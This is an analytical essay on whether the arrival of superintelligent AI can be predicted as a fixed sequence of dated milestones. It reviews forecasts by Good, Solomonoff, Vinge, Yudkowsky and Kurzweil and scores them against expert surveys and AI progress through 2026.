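# Can the rise of superintelligent AI be predicted as a fixed sequence of milestones?

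## What would it mean for superintelligence to arrive by a fixed sequence of milestones?

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Writers on the subject usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Many of them describe progress from existing systems to superintelligence as a series of milestones, which are defined achievements such as the automation of all programming at an AI company. Some attach dates to these milestones. The strongest version of this idea is the fixed-sequence view that the milestones will come in a set order at roughly set dates, whatever people do.

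There is no agreed test for AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study from Georgetown University's Department of Government, Fisher and Severini (2025) deliberately define AGI loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. "A range" could cover ten tasks or ten thousand, so two people can agree on everything a machine did in a given year and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Any dated sequence of milestones that includes AGI has the same problem.

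The usual link from AGI to superintelligence is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes it. Suppose a machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine can design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and human ability falls far behind.

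Good's loop begins with a machine that is already superintelligent. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts the loop earlier, with the first AI to have humanlike ability at AI research. Each improvement then makes AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy improvements run out. The balance between these two effects strongly affects the length of the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. The institute thought a fast takeoff quite possible, partly because it saw software as a harder problem than hardware, so there might be plenty of hardware to run many copies at high speed once the software existed.

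The Singularity is the supposed point at which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to follow. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing ordinary progress, and he himself made superhuman intelligence central to the idea. The term has since been used more broadly, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of what the Singularity is.

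### Four claims inside one

The fixed-sequence view bundles together several claims that people can hold separately:

- Arrival: superintelligence will come.
- Order: the milestones on the way to it have one set order.
- Dates: each milestone has a roughly set date.
- End state: the kind of world that follows has only one possible form.

Giving each milestone its own date implies an order, but few of the other claims imply one another. The milestones could have a strict order even if progress stopped halfway through them. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually, it could come by any of several routes, in any of several centuries, with good or terrible results.

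Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, shows how someone can accept that superintelligence will arrive but reject the rest of the claim. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that neglect only delays a technology, because as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected route eventually takes very little effort or an indirect route opens up. If superintelligence is possible and counts as such a capability, the conjecture implies that it will eventually arrive.

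Bostrom's conjecture does not provide a timetable, though. He accepts that funding decisions bring some capabilities forward, and that history may contain forks at which different technological systems could have developed. He writes that what people do with the capabilities depends on the order in which they arrive, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance. He also notes that the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or if it is within reach but never gets built. The conjecture does not apply if research stops. It is also hard to use for planning because it has no deadline, so the absence of a capability in any particular year cannot refute it.

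The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that production technology in general develops in a set order, though not on set dates. The steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant the steam-mill, and nuclear power the age of electricity. As evidence, he cited inventions that several people made at about the same time, the rarity of sudden leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and scientists' willingness to predict the general nature of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. More fundamentally, he argued that technology is limited by what people know and what they can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit piston to cylinder, and industrial steam power had to wait until the metal-working trade could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

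Heilbroner said his argument does not allow "future timetables of technical discovery", and he admitted that people reasoning about sequences can easily mistake "after" for "because of". His argument is good when one step supplies something the next step needs, but it gives no order for two abilities that don't depend on each other. A list of AI milestones may well contain both kinds of pair.

Vinge gave a rough date for superintelligence but no single path to it. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic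 and military advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. But he left the outcome partly open, because people are free to set the initial conditions. He added that it may be hard to know how to set them well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the prospect of superintelligence seriously but declined to forecast when it would arrive. It also rejected a set end state, remarking that there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were predetermined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has called the Singularity our "destiny", comes nearest to holding all four claims. On Fisher and Severini's account, he draws a single curve from the first chemical structures through life, brains and human technology to a Singularity in the mid-2040s, after which intelligence spreads out and saturates the universe.

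### Determined and predictable

The future can be already settled without anyone being able to predict it. The atmosphere, for example, obeys physical laws, so for practical purposes its state today determines its state next month. Yet forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon a month from now, because small errors in their measurements grow until the calculation is no longer useful.

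Radioactive decay is the opposite case. As far as physicists can tell, each atom decays at a random moment, but large numbers of atoms decay in a very predictable way. Out of N atoms, an average of N × 2^(−t/h) remain after time t, where h is the half-life. From a million atoms, about 500,000 remain after one half-life, typically give or take 500 atoms, or 0.1%.

A run of failed AI forecasts would not prove that history could have gone otherwise, since the path might be fixed but hard to foresee. A correct forecast would not prove that the path was fixed either, because people are often quite predictable even when they have real choices.

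Predictability also comes in degrees, as Bostrom points out, and even ruling out one scenario counts as some predictive knowledge. He adds that predictability need not decrease the further ahead one looks. A traveller's position one hour into a journey may be hard to predict, while her arrival after five hours can be predicted with confidence. Vinge similarly was confident that the Singularity would come, but expected that the event that triggered it would probably surprise even the researchers involved. On that view, the intermediate milestones, which a timetable would list, are the hardest part to predict.

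### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

Different kinds of statements about AI's future fail in different ways. A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is an honest forecast because it would be wrong if superintelligence arrived outside those dates.

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and need not be a prediction of what will happen. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a month-by-month scenario. Scenarios are harder to score than forecasts because one wrong detail does not discredit the whole story.

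A target is a date or achievement that an organisation works to reach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, worked towards what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as the system improves itself, without predicting that it would succeed. Missing a target does not necessarily mean that an organisation misjudged the future, and outsiders who read a target as a forecast credit the organisation with a belief it may not hold.

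A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Vinge made one of these too. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge wrote that if they were right, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s. If the condition of such a forecast turns out false, the forecast remains untested. Many AI timelines also depend on a condition, such as that no government deliberately slows the work, and readers tend to leave it out when they repeat the date.

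### Technological determinism

The words "whatever people do" tie the fixed-sequence view to technological determinism, an older theory that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. *Technological or Media Determinism* (Chandler, 1995) describes it as a theory of social change in which technology is the prime mover of history. In the strong form, technology is the sole or decisive cause of social change, and its social consequences are inevitable or nearly so. In the weak form, technology opens possibilities and applies pressure, but a society may not take up what it offers.

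In the fixed-sequence view, a set order and set dates depend on one half of the definition, that technology develops by its own logic, while a set end state depends on the strong form of the other half, that society has no choice but to adapt. A person can hold one of these claims without the other. Heilbroner believed in a sequence of technologies but urged "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James, about their social effects. He thought computers would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge.

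He also qualified the half he accepted. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country because there was too little government interest or market demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, when technical change was uncontrolled and the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On this view, "whatever people do" holds only while institutions are weak, and people can strengthen them.

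Most scholars of technology now favour some version of social shaping, the view that social choices and interests mould technologies from the start, but public talk about AI often sounds quite different. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses an October 2025 video by the US senator Bernie Sanders as its main example, and reads him as treating AI as an outside force that acts on society. That reading is fair about AI's arrival but less fair about the outcome. In the same video, Sanders called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and for higher taxes on the wealthy, which would make little sense if no one could control the outcome.

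### Why informed people disagree

Fisher and Severini argue that much of the dispute about superintelligence comes from beliefs about history rather than beliefs about computers. They sort people into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range prediction but dispute the models or the rate of growth. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead.

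Fisher and Severini find three questions behind these positions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it if it did. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang. The third is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. If they do, growth speeds up towards a Singularity. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady, and if innovations fall behind, it stagnates.

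Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the shape of technological growth, although they share much of their data. Modis's research on complexity supplied many of the figures in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in them, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. A standard S-curve has the form K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint in time. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly K × e^(r(t−m)), a pure exponential. Early observations therefore fit both curves about equally well and give very little information about where the ceiling lies, so the disagreement rests on what each man assumes about how history continues. Kurzweil agrees that each single technology flattens out, but holds that a new and steeper curve takes over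 each time.

Surveys of experts may reflect such assumptions too. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of AI researchers. Fisher and Severini note that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that people who already take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a poll about it. They infer that the same picture of history probably shaped the answers, which is plausible, though they do not demonstrate it.

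Fisher and Severini's broader thesis calls for similar caution, because it rests on a close reading of prominent writers and does not measure how much of the disagreement is philosophical and how much is technical. They also hold that the three questions are not open to scientific proof, which seems too strong for the question about growth. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, use in the United States stood at about 92 per cent and was still rising. The early data could not have shown that the forecast was wrong, but the next twenty years of data did.

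## Who has set out such sequences, and how did their dates turn out?

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, also tried to date it. His best-known forecast is from 1965, but Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already guessed 1978. He based that guess on a sequence of steps. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years were in human form, so he thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, and science would then develop explosively.

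Good warned that he might be wrong because machines might hit a ceiling. They would then be useful only for finding information, translating languages and quickly writing music and poetry that gifted people would find uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more cautious about the date, thinking it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He saw almost no gap between human-level and superhuman machines, guessing that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would be enough to produce a superhuman one. He said less about why this would happen by 2000. He expected that by about 1980 people and machines working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants. He knew that money was a problem, since simulating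 every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars.

Both dates passed without such a machine. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades, and he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive. "More probable than not" allows for a substantial chance of failure, so the miss does not show that Good was unreasonable. He was also far more accurate about the technology than about the dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network that handled ordinary language well and learned partly by positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026.

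Good made three of the four claims in the fixed-sequence view, those about arrival, dates and, loosely, order. He left the end state open. He thought the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain".

### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, came much closer to a true timetable. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave letters to seven milestones, of which one had already happened:

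- A: the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where the modern phase of AI research began.
- B: a general theory of problem solving, which would cover creative work too.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form.
- E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for.
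- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

He thought B could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, but that 2 to 25 was "much more likely". He thought C and D might follow within five or ten years, E a few years after them, and F not much more than ten years after E. If "a few" means three, his likelier range puts E between about 1995 and 2023, and F between about 2005 and 2033.

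The last step has some mathematics behind it. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Let R be the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then:

- dc/dt = R × x, because money buys more researchers when computing is cheap.
- d(ln x)/dt = A × c, because more researchers make computing cheaper faster.

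Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he thought the existing one did. Dividing the second equation by the first gives x in terms of c, and substituting that back gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. It reaches this "infinity point" in about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

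Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold, and he claimed only that growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely. To set a date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If its price halved every four years, it would be about a thousand times cheaper by 2025, and ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036.

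In an afterthought, he said that his cost estimate for brain-equivalent hardware might be three to ten times too low. At the rate of progress he assumed, that would add only about 6 to 13 years. He also thought he had overstated the size of the machine needed to match the community, by at least as large a factor, so the two errors might cancel.

His timetable has had mixed results. He called B the critical bottleneck, and his likelier range for it ended in 2010, but researchers still have no agreed general theory of problem solving. AI has advanced without one. Language models can read almost any English text, which is most of D, and they solve research problems in mathematics, one of the fields he named for E. Solomonoff had allowed that something "superficially" like E might come without a theory, but he had in mind large collections of hand-written expert rules. On the hardware route,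 nobody in 2025 could buy the equivalent of ten thousand able computer scientists for 100 million dollars, so the 11 years did not start on time.

Solomonoff claimed that the milestones would come in a particular order and gave wide date ranges for them. He said little about the end state, except that it would be exciting and that people might not use their new powers wisely.

### Vinge's window

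Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replaced his forecast of "within thirty years" with a window of 2005 to 2030 so that nobody could keep postponing the date. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

Vinge based his predicted window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is nearly the same, though he did not say he took it from this estimate. About the only sequence in his essay is that hardware would probably get well ahead of the brain before a machine equalled a person, because he expected many false starts with the software.

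Hardware trends are a poor guide to how long the software will take, and Vinge came to see this as the weak point. In 2003 notes to a reprint of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he wrote that the strongest argument against a Singularity was that people might have the raw computing power but never manage to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law for that case, in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same amount to software effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

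Vinge still thought the window reasonable in 2003, and in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) he kept the same dates and called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. However, he dropped biological improvement of the brain from his list of routes and added "Digital Gaia", a dense network of sensors and processors in people and everything they make. He counted the variety of routes among the strongest arguments that the Singularity would come. It is a decent argument for that, but it counts against a fixed order, because with four possible routes there is no single list of milestones to pass.

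Vinge died in 2024 with his window still open. It closes at the end of 2030.

### The 1998 discussion

The first organised examination of such a forecast took place online. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity were too unfocused to test anything, and invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen contributed, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eight of the commentators appear again in a reprint, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

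Hanson's main complaint was about dates. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) granted that superhuman AI might well appear if people kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge expected it within decades, with a transformed world a few years later, and Hanson found almost no analysis to justify the shorter timescale. Vinge had argued by analogy that natural selection tries things out in the real world, humans can try them out much faster in their heads, and computers will run such simulations faster still, so progress should speed up again. Hanson took this to mean that progress depends on processor speed. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years in which brains ran no faster, and that computers had then become vastly faster in the twentieth century with little effect on growth.

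That is a strong reply to the analogy, though it does not rule out an effect that begins only when machines can do the research themselves. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) also used growth since 10,000 BC to estimate when the world economy might switch to a much faster mode, which he thought could happen in roughly another century and a half.

Other commentators questioned the idea. Max More expected institutions and markets to turn any jump in intelligence into a "surge" rather than a Singularity. Nick Bostrom thought it was an open question whether superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology would come first. He also suggested that the future contains several "tracks". Whoever built the first superintelligence would give it certain values, and the world would then move inexorably towards whatever those values favour. On this view, the end state isn't fixed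 until those values are chosen.

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, listed three possibilities, which were no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". He later described a hard takeoff as lasting a few hundred hours and a soft one as lasting decades or more. He then ranked the outcomes as if he were betting, which he called "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff first, followed by an outcome in which there is no Singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

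Eliezer Yudkowsky, who two years later helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a view much closer to a fixed sequence. He wrote that every intelligent race in the cosmos goes through savagery, civilisation and science to a Singularity, unless it dies out first. He divided the Singularity into two stages. In the "Horizon", which may last a generation, the first minds beyond the human level speed up progress and destabilise society. In the "Transcend", an AI that can improve itself sets off a runaway that might take a fraction of a second. He listed these as facts, though he remarked that English has no word for "informed guess", and he had only our own civilisation to check them against.

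Yudkowsky was much more careful about the date. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", but he explained that this was "not a prediction; that's a target date". His actual guess was the same as Vinge's, and he wrote that "the Singularity is when we make it". The same essay therefore gives a fixed order for every race in the universe, but a date that depends on how hard people work. The year 2005 should count as a missed target rather than a failed forecast. Yudkowsky later disowned much of what he wrote in this period.

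People on the mailing list also argued over a simple version of Solomonoff's loop from an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose human-level computers take over the design of computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, after which speed is infinite. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of hardware. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky said he had meant the example only as an illustration. Hanson's reply counts equally against Solomonoff's second equation, in which twice as many researchers cut costs twice as fast.

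### Chislenko's objection

Alexander Chislenko, who worked on software agents, wrote that projecting a trend without analysing its mechanism "is not a law, it's just a mental exercise". He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

He also thought that people choose their trends badly, naturally fixing on whichever variable is about to peak because its growth is the most exciting, and forgetting that they were just as excited about a different one before. They first followed population growth, which for a time fit a neat mathematical "law". When that slowed they plotted energy use, which slowed too, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He added that if engineers could model a small insect's mind and then got a million times more memory and speed, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast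 insects".

The history of failed extrapolations supports Chislenko, but his example of computing has held up less well. He expected people to lose interest in memory and speed before long. But computing power kept growing for decades, and it mattered a great deal for AI because neural networks became much more capable when developers trained them with more of it. No one in 1998 could have predicted this effect from the trend alone. Vinge relied on the same trend and did not explain how hardware would produce intelligence.

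### Kurzweil's dates and how they scored

Ray Kurzweil had a partial answer to Chislenko, because he proposed a mechanism. His "law of accelerating returns" is that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress is exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used it to predict a sequence. Personal computers would match the brain's raw computing power by about 2020. Researchers would have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By 2029, a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine by text and try to tell them apart. The Singularity would follow in 2045.

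The last date comes from a short calculation. Kurzweil put a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion people have about 10^26. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would then add about 10^35 calculations per second annually, or a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He expected machines to equal humanity's total in the 2030s but did not think that a large enough change to count. A billion is hard to defend as anything more than a round number, and a threshold of a million would have made the date several years earlier.

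Kurzweil is unusual in having made many shorter-range predictions that other people could check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters predicting life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he graded his predictions for 2009, from that book and others. He counted 115 of the 147 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a total of 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of the judgements by his nine direct volunteers, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30 per cent true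 and 57 per cent false. One clearly false prediction was that people would produce most of their text by dictating to a computer.

In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 chapter, with 34 volunteers judging 105 statements. The predictions were much less accurate this time, and more than half of the judgements were plain "false".

Armstrong thought the 2009 score was pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead, which seems right, since most of the statements were too specific to compare with coin tosses. But the score is about half of what Kurzweil gave himself, and accuracy fell sharply at twenty years, which casts doubt on using his method to predict as far ahead as 2045. The scores are only indirect evidence about his predictions for 2029 and 2045, because many of the statements concerned how people would use technology, such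 as whether they would routinely wear displays in their glasses. A forecaster could get those wrong and still be right about the growth of computing.

### The dates at the end of 2026

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1962) | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good (1965) | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
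| Solomonoff | General theory of problem solving | 1987–2010 (likelier range) | Failed; his outer limit is 2035 |
| Solomonoff | Ten thousand brain-equivalent machines for $100 million, then the "infinity point" | 2025, then about 2036 | First date missed; second open |
| Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2005 (target) | Missed |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
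| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Hanson | Much faster economic growth | About 2150 | Open |

The open forecasts are mainly open because their dates are later, so the table is not evidence that forecasters improved. Some will also be hard to judge. Kurzweil's 2029 is the easiest because he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under agreed rules that include hours of interviews by a panel of judges. Vinge's window has no such rules. One of his routes was a partnership between person and computer so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and in 1993 he already thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a generous reading, his forecast could come true without anyone building a superintelligent machine.

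## Do AI abilities arrive in the order people expect?

Knowing the order of the milestones would be useful even if nobody could date them, because each one would show how far AI had come and what to expect next. The best test of whether people can predict that order is a series of surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks. AI has now done enough of those tasks, and is far enough behind the predicted dates on others, that we can compare the expected order with the real one.

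### The surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey asked about 32 tasks, each put to a random group of at least 24 people. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in less than a year if it chose to.

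Some respondents named the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, such as ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and used the year when the average reached 50 per cent as the group's median forecast.

The research group AI Impacts has since repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on 2,778 responses from October 2023, when the survey covered six publication venues and 39 tasks. Only 15 to 21 per cent of the people contacted replied each time, but checks on the 2016 and 2023 samples found no sign of a large bias.

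The forecasts in this table come from the 2016 survey, except for the last row, which comes from 2023.

| Milestone | Forecast | Status | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Done in 2019 | 1 year early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not publicly shown by late 2025 | At least 3 years late |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 | Done in 2021 | 3 years early |
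| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Done in 2023 | 3 years early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Limited driverless freight in Texas from 2025 | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 2034 | No known success | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Done in 2025 | 25 years early |
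| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics without further human input | 2050 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | About 24 years early, if human help is allowed |

### How well the order held up

The years given for poker, Python and essays are the judgements of the essayist Scott Alexander, who graded the 2016 forecasts in his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that the researchers guessed too early on six tasks and too late on another six, and he called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He was especially impressed that they had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. But that date comes only from respondents asked to name a year. Combining both versions of the question, as Grace and colleagues did, gives 2026.

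The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. They expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's count, met five milestones that they had placed between four and ten years away. He suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later.

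Those errors are about dates, and the forecasts could still have had the order right. Levermore (2023) tested this on the 2016 survey using the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But he tried only one shuffle, and AI had achieved only 10 of the 32 tasks by then.

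For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. This count was also early, as AI had not yet done most of the tasks.

The order researchers predicted in 2016 has looked worse since 2023. That year, it was credited with placing proving publishable theorems, matching the best Putnam entrants and writing a bestselling novel far in the future, since AI had not yet done any of them. Two years later, AI had reached the Putnam standard but still had not met the milestone for laundry, which the researchers had expected to be among the first.

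Grading also involves a lot of judgement. One task was to outperform professional testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median respondent in 2016 gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2021 and a 50 per cent chance by 2026. *Atari early*, a 2020 assessment, concluded that this was more likely than not already feasible. In 2023, Alexander and Levermore both marked it as not achieved. They were asking whether anyone had publicly done it, whereas the survey had asked whether a good lab could do it.

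### Mathematics and housework

AI's progress in mathematics has departed furthest from the expected order. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. A year later, AFP reported that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90.

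Research-level problems followed quickly. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of problems that can take specialists weeks. The best AI score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared two months later. The conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

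The 2023 survey asked about almost exactly this kind of achievement, in which a machine receives a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without further human input. The Riemann hypothesis is on that list. Grace and colleagues report a median forecast of 27 years, or 2050. An AI-assisted proof may not meet the condition on human input, but it is still far earlier than the surveyed researchers expected.

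The same researchers expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before they expected AI to solve a problem of that kind. No company has publicly shown a robot that can do this from a one-sentence instruction.

Household robots have improved, but much more slowly. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, and in 2025 its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data, though they sometimes failed. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000, and planned to have remote operators guide it through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO that month, a person steered it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

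Driving is somewhere in between. The company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. The forecast for truck driving moved from 2027 in the first survey to about 2035 in the third.

### Why the order surprises people

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old, which is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining sight and movement, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people are not very good at it and find it difficult.

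Good had made a similar point about his small lizard in 1962, but he concluded that the lizard had to come first. In practice, AI developers made a lot of progress on mathematics before they could build anything as agile as a lizard.

Researchers seem to share the intuition that Moravec warned about. When the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common category was "computer and mathematical", with 91 answers. Respondents know well how hard this work is for humans, which may have misled them about how hard it is for machines.

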